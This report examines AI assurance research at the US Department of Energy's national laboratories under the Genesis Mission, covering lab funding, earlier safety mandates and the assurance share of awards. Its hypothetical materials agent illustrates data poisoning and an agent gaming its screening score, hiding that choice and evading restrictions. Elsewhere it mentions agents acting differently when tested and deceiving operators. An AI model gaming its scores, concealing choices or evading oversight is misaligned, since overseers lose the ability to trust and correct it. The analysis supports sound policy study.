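# AI Assurance Research at the US Department of Energy's National Laboratories After the Genesis Mission

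## The laboratories, the Genesis Mission and what AI assurance means

The United States Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, whose research ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons design. In November 2025, President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort led by the Department to speed up science with artificial intelligence (AI). AI assurance is research and testing to determine whether an AI system can be relied on. The Mission plans to have AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps of a task with little supervision, choose and run experiments. This makes assurance a practical matter, because someone has to determine whether the agents' work can be trusted.

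### Who runs the laboratories

Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories, and federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The use of contractors goes back to the Second World War, when the government created Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to help build the atomic bomb and had trouble recruiting scientists under its own employment rules. Legally, the 16 contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centers. Their staff work for the contractor, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply (Gallo 2026, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*). The contractor gets unusual access to government data and facilities, and in return must keep the laboratory objective and free of conflicts of interest. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, and Stanford University runs SLAC. Battelle, a nonprofit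 research organization, has run Pacific Northwest under the same contract since 1964.

Each laboratory answers to a steward, one of the Department's program offices. The Office of Science, which funds most of the Department's basic research, is steward of ten, including Argonne, Oak Ridge, Lawrence Berkeley and Pacific Northwest. Most of their research is open, and they host supercomputers, particle accelerators and X-ray sources that outside scientists can use. The Office grades each laboratory's contractor every year. The grade determines the contractor's fee and its chance of a contract extension, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*.

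The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, is the steward of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. These three laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons and vouch for their reliability. They also publish a good deal of open research, but much of their work is classified, so outsiders will probably undercount their AI work. The undercount could be large because these are the biggest laboratories. The table totals fiscal 2025 costs by steward, using figures from the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026).

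| Steward | Laboratories | Total costs | Part paid by outside customers | Discretionary research (on top of total costs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 10 | $8.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $232 million |
| NNSA | 3 | $11.9 billion | $2.1 billion | $669 million |
| Other Department offices | 4 | $3.5 billion | $0.7 billion | $106 million |

### How research money reaches a laboratory

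Most of the money comes from the Department's own programs. Congress funds each program, which then allocates research money to the laboratories every year. The most important program for AI methods is Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), part of the Office of Science. It received $1.016 billion of the Office's $8.24 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Only part of ASCR's budget can go to AI, because it also has to cover supercomputers, networks and applied mathematics.

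Programs also hold competitions, some of which are open only to the laboratories and decided after peer review. In one of these, the Department of Energy's *Robotics and Automation Testbeds for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, ASCR offered $30 million for two or three projects lasting three years each. Only $2 million was to come from the fiscal 2026 budget, and the rest depends on what Congress appropriates later. For other subjects, the Department issues a laboratory call alongside a public notice of funding, as it did with *Quantum Outposts on the Energy and Intensity Frontiers* (2025).

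A laboratory can also choose projects for itself. It pays for them through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), a discretionary fund raised by adding a small percentage to the overhead on all its work. Laboratory staff propose the projects, and the Department reviews each one and must agree to it before work begins. In fiscal 2025 the laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 LDRD projects, about $380,000 each. The weapons laboratories have far more of this freedom than the others, accounting for about half of all laboratory costs but two-thirds of discretionary research. The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* gives them between 5 and 7 percent of the Department's national security money for LDRD.

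Finally, federal agencies outside the Department and some private customers paid the laboratories about $4.0 billion for work in fiscal 2025, through what the Department calls Strategic Partnership Projects. Sandia did $1.4 billion of this work, which accounted for 29 percent of Sandia's costs. Gallo notes that a laboratory may take on work for another agency only if the private sector lacks the capability, and the Department examines requests more closely once outside work grows large relative to a laboratory's operating budget.

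These routes differ greatly in how visible they make the work. In a competitive call, the Department publicly states what it wants. A discretionary project may appear only as a line in an annual list, and a job for an intelligence agency may not appear publicly at all. Some laboratory may therefore be working on a subject that is missing from the Genesis Mission's calls. However, a single discretionary project hardly amounts to a program, since one of average size pays for perhaps one or two researchers.

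### The Genesis Mission

The goal of the Genesis Mission is to make American science and engineering twice as productive within ten years and to double their impact, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Darío Gil, the Department's Under Secretary for Science, leads it and can draw on all 17 laboratories and roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. The founding order committed no money, as McKenzie (2025) noted the next day in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*. Funding came later, and the first year's cohort included 297 projects, according to the Department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). As that title suggests, the Department has begun to write "Super Intelligence",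 or SI, where it used to write AI, apparently for the same technology. NNSA is handling the Mission's security-focused challenges through a separate mechanism, so the open competitions cover only the civilian side.

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Department to build an American Science and Security Platform that connects supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and agents, and robotic laboratories. The Office of Science funds two of the platform's main components. The American Science Cloud (AmSC), led by Oak Ridge, hosts data and models and gives scientists a common way to access computers at different sites. In May 2026 it already offered a gateway to commercial companies' models, but only people at the Department's laboratories could log in, according to *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026). The Transformational AI Models Consortium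 (ModCon), led by Argonne National Laboratory, builds the scientific models, including some that Argonne describes as "self-improving". ModCon's organisation chart (2026) shows one team for evaluation, under Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley, and another for "AI Security & Safety", under Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest. Companies and universities take part through a separate body, the Genesis Mission Consortium, which matches them with laboratory teams. One of its four working groups covers AI model development and validation.

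### Four ways an AI system can fail

A hypothetical AI agent proposes new alloys for the inside of a nuclear reactor. It reads a database of past radiation tests, predicts which mixtures of metals will survive, and has a robotic laboratory cast and test samples. It then uses the results to propose the next batch. The Genesis Mission calls for all of these capabilities. The executive order calls for agents that "explore design spaces, evaluate experimental outcomes, and automate workflows". The national challenges announced by the Department of Energy include autonomous laboratories and materials designed to order, with development times cut from decades to months.

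The simplest failure is that the model is wrong. Some steels hardly swell under radiation until the dose passes a threshold, and then they swell fast. If nearly all the records in the database come from below the threshold, the agent may confidently predict that a new steel will keep its shape for the life of the reactor. Nobody meant any harm, and the agent had the right goal. The remedies are those that engineers have long applied to computer simulations, such as testing a few samples at high doses and attaching a realistic margin of uncertainty to every prediction.

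Now suppose the agent would have been right, but a foreign intelligence service has slipped false test records into the database that make one family of brittle alloys look excellent. This kind of attack is called data poisoning. It is harder to catch than ordinary error because the attacker chooses where the agent goes wrong. The scientists can check the agent against a random sample of old experiments and find that it does very well, since the false records affect only the alloys the attacker cares about.

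A user can misuse the agent even when it works correctly. For example, someone with a valid or stolen login could ask it for a metal strong enough for the rotors of centrifuges that enrich uranium. The agent could then make accurate predictions from clean data, and the robotic laboratory could make the samples. LawAI, a legal research organisation, raised this sort of dual-use concern about the Mission soon after its launch, arguing that oversight needs modernising as AI, large datasets and automated laboratories accelerate research.

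Misalignment means the system pursues an aim its makers did not intend. The scientists cannot wait forty years to see how an alloy performs in a reactor, so they score the agent on how many of its candidates pass a quick screening test. Training on that score favours anything that raises the count, so the agent may learn to request tests at temperatures where almost any alloy passes. Every figure in its reports would then be accurate, with no tampering and no dishonest user, but the alloys would be no better than before. If the agent also hid this choice from the scientists, or worked around their efforts to restrict it, the problem would start to become loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

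Error and misalignment can produce the same behavior. An agent that discards a failed test as an instrument fault may have misread the instrument, or it may have learned in training that discarding failures raises its score. A more capable agent should misread instruments less often, but it may find more ways to raise its score.

### Why work on one failure may not help with another

Some precautions guard against several failures at once. Requiring a person to approve every order to the robotic laboratory hinders a saboteur, a malicious user and a misaligned agent. Having a second laboratory repeat the agent's best experiments under realistic conditions will expose honest mistakes and some gaming of the score.

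Other precautions help much less than they seem to. A margin of uncertainty that the agent computes from poisoned records is as unreliable as the records. Teaching the agent to refuse weapons-related requests does not improve its predictions about swelling. Progress on one failure can make another worse, because a more accurate agent is also more useful to the person who wants centrifuge rotors. A large budget for making scientific AI accurate is therefore good evidence that the laboratories take error seriously, but almost no evidence of how seriously they take misuse or misalignment.

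Two methods apply to all of these failures. One is evaluation, which means giving a system chosen tasks and scoring what it does. To look for error, scientists can withhold some test results from the agent and compare them with its predictions. They can plant false records to see whether the agent is misled, or have weapons experts pose as malicious users. To look for misalignment, they can deliberately leave a loophole in the screening test and see whether the agent uses it. An evaluation is evidence only about the failure its designers had in mind, so a good score for accuracy is not evidence about the other three. Misalignment is also harder to evaluate because an agent that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in each.

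Interpretability is research into why a model produces the outputs it does, including what happens inside it. With the materials agent, researchers might discover that its predictions depend less on an alloy's composition than on which laboratory supplied the record. That could be an accidental quirk or a sign that someone poisoned the data. The same kind of study might help explain why the agent discarded the failed test. A project labelled interpretability may also have nothing to do with misalignment and may simply help a physicist check a prediction.

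Official language blurs these differences. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* promises "trustworthy scientific output", which most naturally means correct results. In an essay that McKenzie quotes, Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler similarly asked for "verifiable results", with the data and code open to public scrutiny. The order's provisions on protecting the Platform cover classification, supply chains and cybersecurity, which mostly concern attacks and unauthorized access. In another presentation, ModCon (2026) puts "Safety, security, assurance" on a single line of its list of capabilities. The name of Hodas's team, "AI Security & Safety", is similarly broad. It could cover work on poisoned data, dangerous requests or agents that game their scores, and only the team's projects can show which of these it does.

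## What the laboratories were asked to do about AI safety before the Genesis Mission

Between 2019 and 2025, several research plans, presidential orders and legislative proposals addressed AI safety at the Department of Energy. The binding ones mostly concerned misuse, above all whether a model could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Research on misalignment appears most clearly in a Senate bill that never became law. None of these documents set aside money specifically for AI safety, so the Department's spending on it is much harder to establish than its duties.

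### Interpretability and robustness in 2019

In January 2018, ASCR held a workshop on what research it should fund in machine learning for science. *Basic Research Needs Workshop for Scientific Machine Learning* (Baker, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists the six priorities that resulted. Three were foundations for every method: models should respect known science, be interpretable and be robust. The other three were about using machine learning to analyze large datasets, improve simulations and automate decisions.

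Baker and colleagues used "interpretability" to mean that scientists could check whether a model relied on the right variables and physical laws. They noted that more complex models tend to give better results but are harder to understand. They called for new ways to explore and visualize complex models, and for measures of how much two models differ. A physicist could use such tools to check that the hypothetical materials agent's predictions of swelling depend on temperature and radiation dose in the way theory implies. This would help catch errors, but it would do little to expose an agent that games its screening test, because the physics in its predictions could be sound.

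Robustness meant that results should not depend heavily on small changes in the training data, on modeling choices or on computational errors. Baker and colleagues wanted proof that methods are "well-posed". In mathematics, a problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes only slightly when the inputs change slightly. If removing a handful of old test records made the agent reverse its conclusion about a steel, its method would fail this standard. Adversarial robustness, meaning robustness against a deliberate attacker, is usually harder to show because the attacker picks the change that does the most damage.

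Both priorities therefore dealt mainly with error. Baker and colleagues also saw machine learning as a complement to physics-based models, which they thought it was "unlikely to ever replace". Their priority on automation raised the question of how to divide decisions between people and machines, but in 2018 they had little reason to worry about agents with their own aims.

The 2019 report made recommendations but provided no funding. It lists ASCR's relevant funding calls since 2005, all under the three uses and none under interpretability or robustness. This classification probably understates the earlier work, because two of the calls funded uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far off a model may be. Stefan Wild, who helped organize the workshop, now leads ModCon's evaluation team.

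In January 2021, Congress gave the Department's AI research a statutory basis. The law directs the Department to advance AI and to "improve the reliability" of AI methods, according to Counsel Stack's *Department of Energy artificial intelligence research program*. Congress authorized $200 million for fiscal 2021, rising to $262 million for fiscal 2025, according to the legal reference site PolicyRisk. An authorization permits spending, but Congress must appropriate the money separately. These sums covered the whole program, so they don't show how much was meant for assurance.

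### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.1(b) gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan AI evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests) and to start carrying out the plan. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could produce nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to work for the more capable models that developers would probably build soon. The Department also had to develop guardrails to reduce these risks.

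This is mostly a list of ways to misuse a model. Biden's order also recognized loss of control, because it defined a dangerous "dual-use foundation model" to include models that could evade human oversight through deception. But section 4.1(b) did not require the Department of Energy to test for that. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about their own tests for self-replication.

The order also pushed the Department to build AI. According to *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, a presentation by the Argonne computer scientist Rick Stevens (2024), the Department had to work with companies, universities and other agencies on foundation models for science, energy and national security. Foundation models are large models that users can adapt to many tasks.

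A president cannot appropriate money, and Biden told the Department to carry out the evaluation plan only as far as "available appropriations" allowed. The Department therefore had to pay for the required work from budgets that Congress had approved for other purposes.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about six months after the deadline for the plan. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes the order as defunct. The Department was already referring to its AI testbeds in October 2024, in a statement about an agreement with Commerce. Revocation ended the obligation to maintain and extend this work, but did not by itself eliminate existing tools.

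The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page last modified in May 2026, still lists adversarial testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with testbeds and model assessments. The page is weak evidence about staff or budgets, since such text can easily stay online after the work it describes has ended. NNSA's tests of commercial models are better evidence that some of the work continued.

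### The 2024 memorandum

The most detailed instructions came in the national security memorandum that the White House (2024) issued in October 2024. It gave NNSA 120 days to develop a way of rapidly testing whether AI models add to nuclear and radiological risks. NNSA had to:

- set up secure facilities for classified and unclassified tests, and technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' models into them;
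- write automated tests, update them regularly and build an interface for human red-teamers, who probe a model for dangerous behavior;
- finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model, testing it both as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that could make it more capable.

Testing modified models matters because a malicious user who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can retrain the model. The Department also had to report to the president every year on its findings and on whether its test methods were good enough.

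For chemical and biological weapons, the Department had to help write a roadmap for classified evaluations and set up a pilot project within 270 days. Earlier in 2024, it had signed an agreement with Commerce on the same subject. The agreement also provided for joint research on AI safety and let Commerce's AI Safety Institute draw on the laboratories' expertise (Department of Energy, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, 2024).

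The memorandum covered research as well as testing. Under the memorandum, eight agencies, including the Department, were to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness, with interpretability given as an example, and on the security, robustness and reliability of AI systems. This is the clearest instruction to do basic assurance research that any president gave the Department before Genesis. However, it set no deadline, required no product and applied only "as appropriate", so an agency could do very little and still comply.

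The Department of Energy does not seem to have treated AI safety research as a central duty. Its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) summarized the memorandum in seven points, which cover testing, large computing facilities, supply chains, permits and hiring, but not this research. The Department presented the list as partial, so the omission suggests that it put less emphasis on the research but is not evidence of whether the research took place.

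Commerce was again assigned the work most closely related to misalignment. Its AI Safety Institute was to seek companies' cooperation in testing at least two frontier models before release. The tests would cover, among other dangers, whether a model could carry out malicious behavior autonomously or automate the development of other models that could. The Energy Department's tests concerned what people might do with a model's help.

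All of the Department's deadlines for this testing fell after Trump took office. Trump apparently did not revoke the memorandum along with the executive order, since AGORA's entry, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, lists it as enacted and does not mark it defunct. The mandate to test AI for nuclear risks therefore probably outlasted Biden's order.

### FASST and what Congress paid for

The Department of Energy wanted a much larger AI program. In July 2024 it published a roadmap for one, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), according to its *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to establish FASST six days earlier.

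Faster science was already part of the case for FASST. In his May 2024 presentation, Stevens complained that the government had focused on reducing AI's risks when it should have been investing in AI's advantages. He also argued that the Department could be a neutral source of expertise on AI risks, independent of the companies the government might want to regulate.

The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), divided FASST into data, computing infrastructure, models and applications. Safety was in the name of the models pillar: "safe and trustworthy AI models and systems", to which a Senate committee later added "secure". The name suggests more assurance research than the pillar contained. The bill lists five tasks under it:

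- develop the mathematics, computer science and engineering needed for frontier AI;
- build "best-in-class" foundation models;
- use "counter-adversarial" AI against threats to infrastructure, energy security and nonproliferation;
- set up research on AI risks, reliability, safety, trustworthiness and alignment;
- develop the means for government and companies to use AI safely.

Only the last two are mainly about assurance. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, described the Department's pitch for the pillar simply as developing frontier models for science.

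Manchin and Murkowski's bill dealt with misalignment more directly than either of Biden's directives to the Department. It defines alignment as research "to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions". It would have created a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, starting with a list of dangers relevant to the Department. The list had to include an AI system's ability to deceive a human operator and to act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions. The committee added vulnerability to data compromise by attackers. Under the bill as written, FASST would have covered error, attack, misuse and misalignment.

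The original bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, more than twice ASCR's entire budget for fiscal 2024. It would have given at least eight new AI centers $30 million or more each per year, but it reserved no share for safety. The committee's version, from November 2024, dropped both the $2.4 billion and the minimum for each center. A House bill would have provided $300 million a year, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). Neither bill became law.

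When the Department announced FASST, Dabbs (2024) reported in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that it needed new money from Congress. Lockwood noted that it was still unfunded in November 2024. In March 2025, Trump signed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that mostly extends the previous year's spending and leaves little room for new programs. Congress seems never to have funded FASST under that name, although the Department may have paid for similar work from its existing budgets.

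Congress did fund work resembling parts of FASST. A July 2025 law appropriated $150 million for the laboratories to prepare their scientific data for AI and begin work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering. The text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, contains no equivalent of FASST's alignment research or its program on AI risks. The omission is striking because people have fewer chances to notice that a model's aims have drifted when the model improves itself. Still, the law did not forbid the Department from spending part of the money on safety.

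### From FASST's pillars to Genesis's

The Department of Energy's March 2026 presentation, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, lists four pillars for the Mission, three of which closely match FASST's.

| FASST (2024) | Genesis Mission (March 2026) |
|---|---|
| Data | Data |
| Computing infrastructure | Infrastructure |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI models and systems | Models |
| Applications | No separate pillar, but 26 science and technology challenges |
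| No separate pillar, but the bill required partnerships | Partnerships |

The Department has dropped the three adjectives from its models pillar. This shows a change in what it chose to advertise, but is weaker evidence of a change in research, because most of the old pillar was about building models. According to the same presentation, ModCon's evaluation and safety teams, like its other teams, make reusable software components and work with the groups tackling the science challenges. This sounds closer to technical support than to the research program on AI risks in the FASST bill, though a support team can also do research.

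The documents also differ in kind, since Manchin and Murkowski were drafting legal duties and the Department was describing a program to potential applicants. Congress had never funded the program that the missing adjectives described, which limits how much their absence counts as a loss.

### The AI Action Plan

By the time Genesis began, the White House had also proposed that another agency lead some assurance research. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended a program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, would lead it in partnership with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly Commerce's AI Safety Institute.

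The plan gave the Department of Energy smaller roles in this area. It listed the Department among several agencies that should organize a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security vulnerabilities. It also gave the Department a role in developing the science of AI evaluation, and called for it to invest in testbeds with the National Science Foundation. These were policy recommendations, and the plan itself provided no money for them.

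Under this division of work, officials could reasonably regard interpretability and control research as DARPA's job, which may explain any shortage of it in the Department's own calls. The laboratories could still do the research, because DARPA could pay them for it as an outside customer.

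## What the Genesis Mission's order requires and what its money buys

Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission, requires the Department of Energy to secure its new AI platform and vet the people who use it. It does not require the Department to find out whether the AI gives correct answers or pursues the aims its makers intended. In July 2026 the Department selected 278 projects from the Mission's first open competition. About ten are mainly about assurance, and eight of those deal with attacks. Together the ten probably cost $5.0 million to $7.5 million, or roughly 2 percent of the sum the Department advertised.

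### The order's rules

Most of the order, as the Federal Register printed it, sets deadlines for building the Platform. The Secretary of Energy had 90 days to identify computers for the Mission and 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one scientific challenge. The provisions most relevant to assurance cover security and record-keeping.

| Section | What the Department or other agencies must do | Failure this could help prevent |
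|---|---|---|
| 3(b) | Run the Platform under rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity | Attack, misuse |
| 3(d)(i) | Choose the first data and models, and track their provenance | Error, attack |
| 3(d)(ii) | Plan how to bring in outside datasets, with cybersecurity measures | Attack |
| 3(e) | Review robotic laboratories and the technical standards they need | Possibly error |
| 5(a)(iii) | Encourage agencies that contribute data to follow good cybersecurity practice | Attack |
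| 5(c)(iii) | Set strict data-access and cybersecurity rules for outside collaborators, including on export controls | Attack, misuse |
| 5(c)(iv) | Vet and authorize users | Attack, misuse |

Nearly all of this protects the Platform from outsiders. Vetting also makes misuse harder, but the order does not explicitly require monitoring of what approved users ask the agents to do.

Provenance tracking, or recording where data came from and who has changed it, is the only provision that clearly helps against error. Suppose the hypothetical materials agent wrongly predicts that a steel will keep its shape. With good provenance records, scientists could trace the error to a laboratory with a faulty instrument or to someone who forged data. But they would first have to notice the error, and the order does not require anyone to test the models.

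The words "safety", "trustworthy" and "interpretability" do not appear in the order. "Alignment" does, but it refers to how well the list of scientific challenges fits the administration's research priorities. An order could require careful validation without using any of these words, but the full text of this one contains no such requirement.

The Secretary must also report to the president every year. The first report was due by November 24, 2026, and each one must cover six subjects:

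- the Platform's status and capabilities;
- progress in connecting the laboratories and other research partners;
- users, including students and their training;
- research results, such as scientific advances, publications and prototypes;
- partnerships with companies and other organizations;
- any legal authority or help from other agencies that the Mission still needs.

The Secretary could discuss reliability when reporting on the Platform's capabilities, but the order does not require it. If AI agents produced a hundred published discoveries and other laboratories failed to reproduce thirty of them, the Secretary could report all hundred without mentioning the failures. The 2024 national security memorandum was stricter because it required annual reports to cover the quality of the Department's test methods.

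The gap has innocent explanations. The order is a plan for building something, and it lets the Secretary set priorities, so the Department can fund assurance research. The order also calls for agencies to avoid duplicating one another's work, which could give officials another reason to leave interpretability and control to DARPA. The Department's spending is therefore better evidence of its priorities than the order's wording.

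### The Mission's funding

The Department of Energy announced the first funding, over $320 million, in December 2025 (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). Part came from the July 2025 law on "self-improving" models and the rest from other appropriations. The money paid for AmSC, ModCon, 14 projects in robotics and laboratory automation, and 37 "foundational AI" awards for curating data and building models. Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm, puts AmSC's share at $40 million and ModCon's at $30 million. The Department's announcement doesn't give a breakdown, so these figures are only a rough guide.

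In March 2026 the Department opened the Mission's first competition for research teams, which it expected to cost $293.76 million (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). The competition offered Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and much larger Phase II awards for three years.

On July 22, the Department announced the first 278 projects it had selected. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a $60 million project to deliver nuclear facilities faster and cut their operating costs. Selection only opened negotiations, so some of these projects may never receive money. The Department gave no total for the awards, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear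 is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*.

In October the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I awards. With the July selections, that makes 296 projects. The first year's cohort has 297, so the Department may have added one in between.

| Date | What the Department announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AmSC, ModCon, 14 robotics projects and 37 foundational AI awards | Over $320 million |
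| March 2026 | The 2026 call | $293.76 million expected |
| July 2026 | 278 projects from the call | No total, but one project gets $60 million |
| October 2026 | 12 Phase II and six Phase I awards | $159 million for Phase II |

The awards already seem to exceed the $293.76 million advertised in March. If every July project except the $60 million one is a Phase I award, the July projects cost $199 million to $268 million. October's awards bring the total to between $361 million and $431 million. The likely reason is that the advertised amount covers only past and current budgets, as the call's wording suggests, while the three-year awards will draw partly on future ones. The call's total is therefore an imperfect base for calculating what share of the funding goes to any kind of research.

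On the day of the July selections, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described a much larger total, made up of commitments by more than 15 federal agencies that included datasets and research facilities as well as awards. The ten assurance projects would come to about 0.1 percent of $5 billion, but that would understate assurance's share if other agencies are also paying for such work. The same day, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from its partners. Some of this is direct funding, but it also includes computing credits and access to companies' models, which are hard to value. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reported in October on $96 million for early-career researchers, which is separate from the Phase II awards.

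The 2026 call also leaves out NNSA's challenges, which NNSA funds separately. According to the White House, NNSA and the Pentagon plan to use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon components, including nuclear ones. NNSA also plans to automate tests of new materials and to trace nuclear debris to its source. Mistakes in this work could do serious harm, so NNSA may well be paying for assurance that won't appear on any public list. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia lead more than 20 of the July projects. But the Department accepted only proposals whose results could be published, so a team could not have proposed a classified test of whether a model helps bomb-makers.

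### How the 2026 call works

Applicants had to choose among 99 focus areas, which the Department grouped under 21 topics. Seventeen of the topics are scientific and engineering challenges, such as fusion and critical minerals. The other four are needs that many projects share, such as better scientific software and cybersecurity.

A Phase I team could address only one focus area, and an institution could lead only one application in each area. The Department rejects applications without expert review if they do not respond to the call's objectives. Under these rules, a university group that wanted to study whether laboratory agents game their scores would have had to present the idea as work on a listed focus area such as autonomous laboratories or hypothesis generation.

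The Department judges success by what it calls "AI advantage", a measurable gain in a research workflow from using AI. Phase I teams build a workflow and measure the gain, and after six months the Department decides whether each project should continue. It suggested measures such as better predictions, faster experiments and quicker discoveries. Assurance projects don't fit this test well. A team that showed nobody should trust a popular fusion model would have done valuable work without making any experiment faster. But the Department also let teams propose their own measures, so a cybersecurity team could propose the share of false records it catches.

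The Department told reviewers to weigh the following criteria in descending order of importance:

1. scientific or technical merit and impact;
2. approach, methods and feasibility;
3. the team, its resources and its management;
4. commercial potential, for applied projects only;
5. budget and cost-effectiveness.

For fundamental research, "AI advantage" is part of the most important criterion. Reviewers consider protection against error mainly under methods, where they judge whether the research design is sound and, for applied projects, whether the tests are rigorous and realistic. None of the listed questions is specifically about tampering, misuse or unintended aims, but a reviewer could raise these under a general question about a project's risks.

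Most of the money per project comes in Phase II. A Phase I team spends about $670,000 to $1 million a year. The Department planned for Phase II teams to spend three to five times as much per year for three years, or $6 million to $15 million in total. Klein (2026), in *DOE Launches $293 Million Genesis Mission for National Science Challenges*, gives the same range. The 12 awards in October averaged $13.25 million, near the top of that range.

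### Focus areas about assurance

Six of the 99 focus areas are mainly about assurance, and three of these deal with error. Area 16.C covers uncertainty in models of the power grid, including how AI might increase or reduce it. Area 18.E covers AI tools for scientific software that come with guarantees of numerical correctness. Area 19.A, "Trustworthy Mathematical and Symbolic Reasoning", is less clearly about assurance, because the Department mainly asked for models that are provably better at mathematics.

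The three focus areas under topic 20 deal with attacks. 20.A covers finding and fixing weaknesses in scientific AI models, 20.B covers detecting tampered data, and 20.C covers catching an attack while a model is training or running. ASCR is the only office behind five of the six assurance focus areas, and it shares the sixth, 16.C, with other offices. Offices that fund a particular science or energy technology mostly did not ask for assurance research as a subject in its own right.

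They did ask for some of it inside scientific projects. The nuclear energy office wanted "explainable" AI with rigorous verification and validation, and it encouraged teams building autonomous reactor systems to work on provable cybersecurity. Teams modeling the grid under focus area 16.A should include a rigorous statistical account of uncertainty. Under 16.B, grid operators must be able to understand and check the AI's recommendations. Focus area 12.B is for interpretable models of how materials behave under stress, and one of the many aims of 18.G is to reduce hallucinations in computer code. Nearly all of this work guards against error. It may well receive more money in total than the three focus areas on error, but the Department did not say how much of each project's budget should go to it.

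No focus area is about preventing misuse. The Department addressed misuse through conditions on the awards. It reminded applicants of export controls on potentially dual-use technology, and its award conditions include a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. These are sensible precautions for biology projects, but they do not fund research on how an AI model might help a malicious user.

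No focus area covers misalignment either. The closest is in nuclear energy, where the Department wanted AI to help design and license reactors "under human authority". Human approval is a useful precaution, but it is different from studying misalignment. Elsewhere the Department asked for more autonomy. Under focus area 11.A it wanted robots that reduce human intervention in laboratories, and under 16.A it wanted a model of the power grid that can improve itself. In its description of topic 19, it proposed agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyze the results on their own.

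### Awards about assurance

In July the Department of Energy (2026) published the title, lead scientist and lead institution of each of the 278 projects. Judging by their titles, ten are mainly meant to check or protect AI-driven science. That count excludes projects whose titles merely describe a scientific tool as safe, robust or interpretable.

| Lead institution | Title | Failure |
|---|---|---|
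| University of Arizona | PARSE: Physics-Informed Adversarial Robustness for Scientific AI-Enabled Workflows | Attack |
| Old Dominion University | Physics-Aware Guardrails for Real-Time Integrity Protection of AI-Driven Scientific Workflows | Attack |
| University of Arkansas | An Autonomous Framework for Adversarial Robustness and Resilience … in Power Grids | Attack |
| North Carolina State University | Agent-based Autonomous Adversarial Defense in Agentic AI Scientific Workflows | Attack |
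| Argonne National Laboratory | SPOTTER-AI: Scientific Provenance-Oriented Threat Tracing and Attribution for Genesis Workflows | Attack |
| University of Texas at Arlington | Real-Time Trust and Resilience for AI-Driven EPICS Scientific Workflows | Attack |
| University of North Dakota | Adversarial Robustness Framework for AI Models in Battery Management and Energy Science Workflows | Attack |
| University of Hawaii | STRATOS: Security and Trust Runtime Architecture for Time-critical Operational Science | Attack |
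| University of North Carolina at Charlotte | CASCADE: Composable Assurance … with Agentic Error Governance | Error |
| Johns Hopkins University | Neuro-Symbolic Synthesis of Verified Computational Physics Code for Scientific Discovery | Error |

STRATOS is the weakest entry because its title does not mention AI. It still counts because monitoring security while a system runs is close to what the Department wanted under 20.C.

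David Gleich's project at Purdue, "Source Inversion", is one of the harder cases to decide. It would build a provenance module for scientific foundation models. If the module traces a model's answers to the data behind them, it could help expose errors and poisoned data, but it could also just help scientists credit their sources. The purpose is unclear from the title, so the project does not count.

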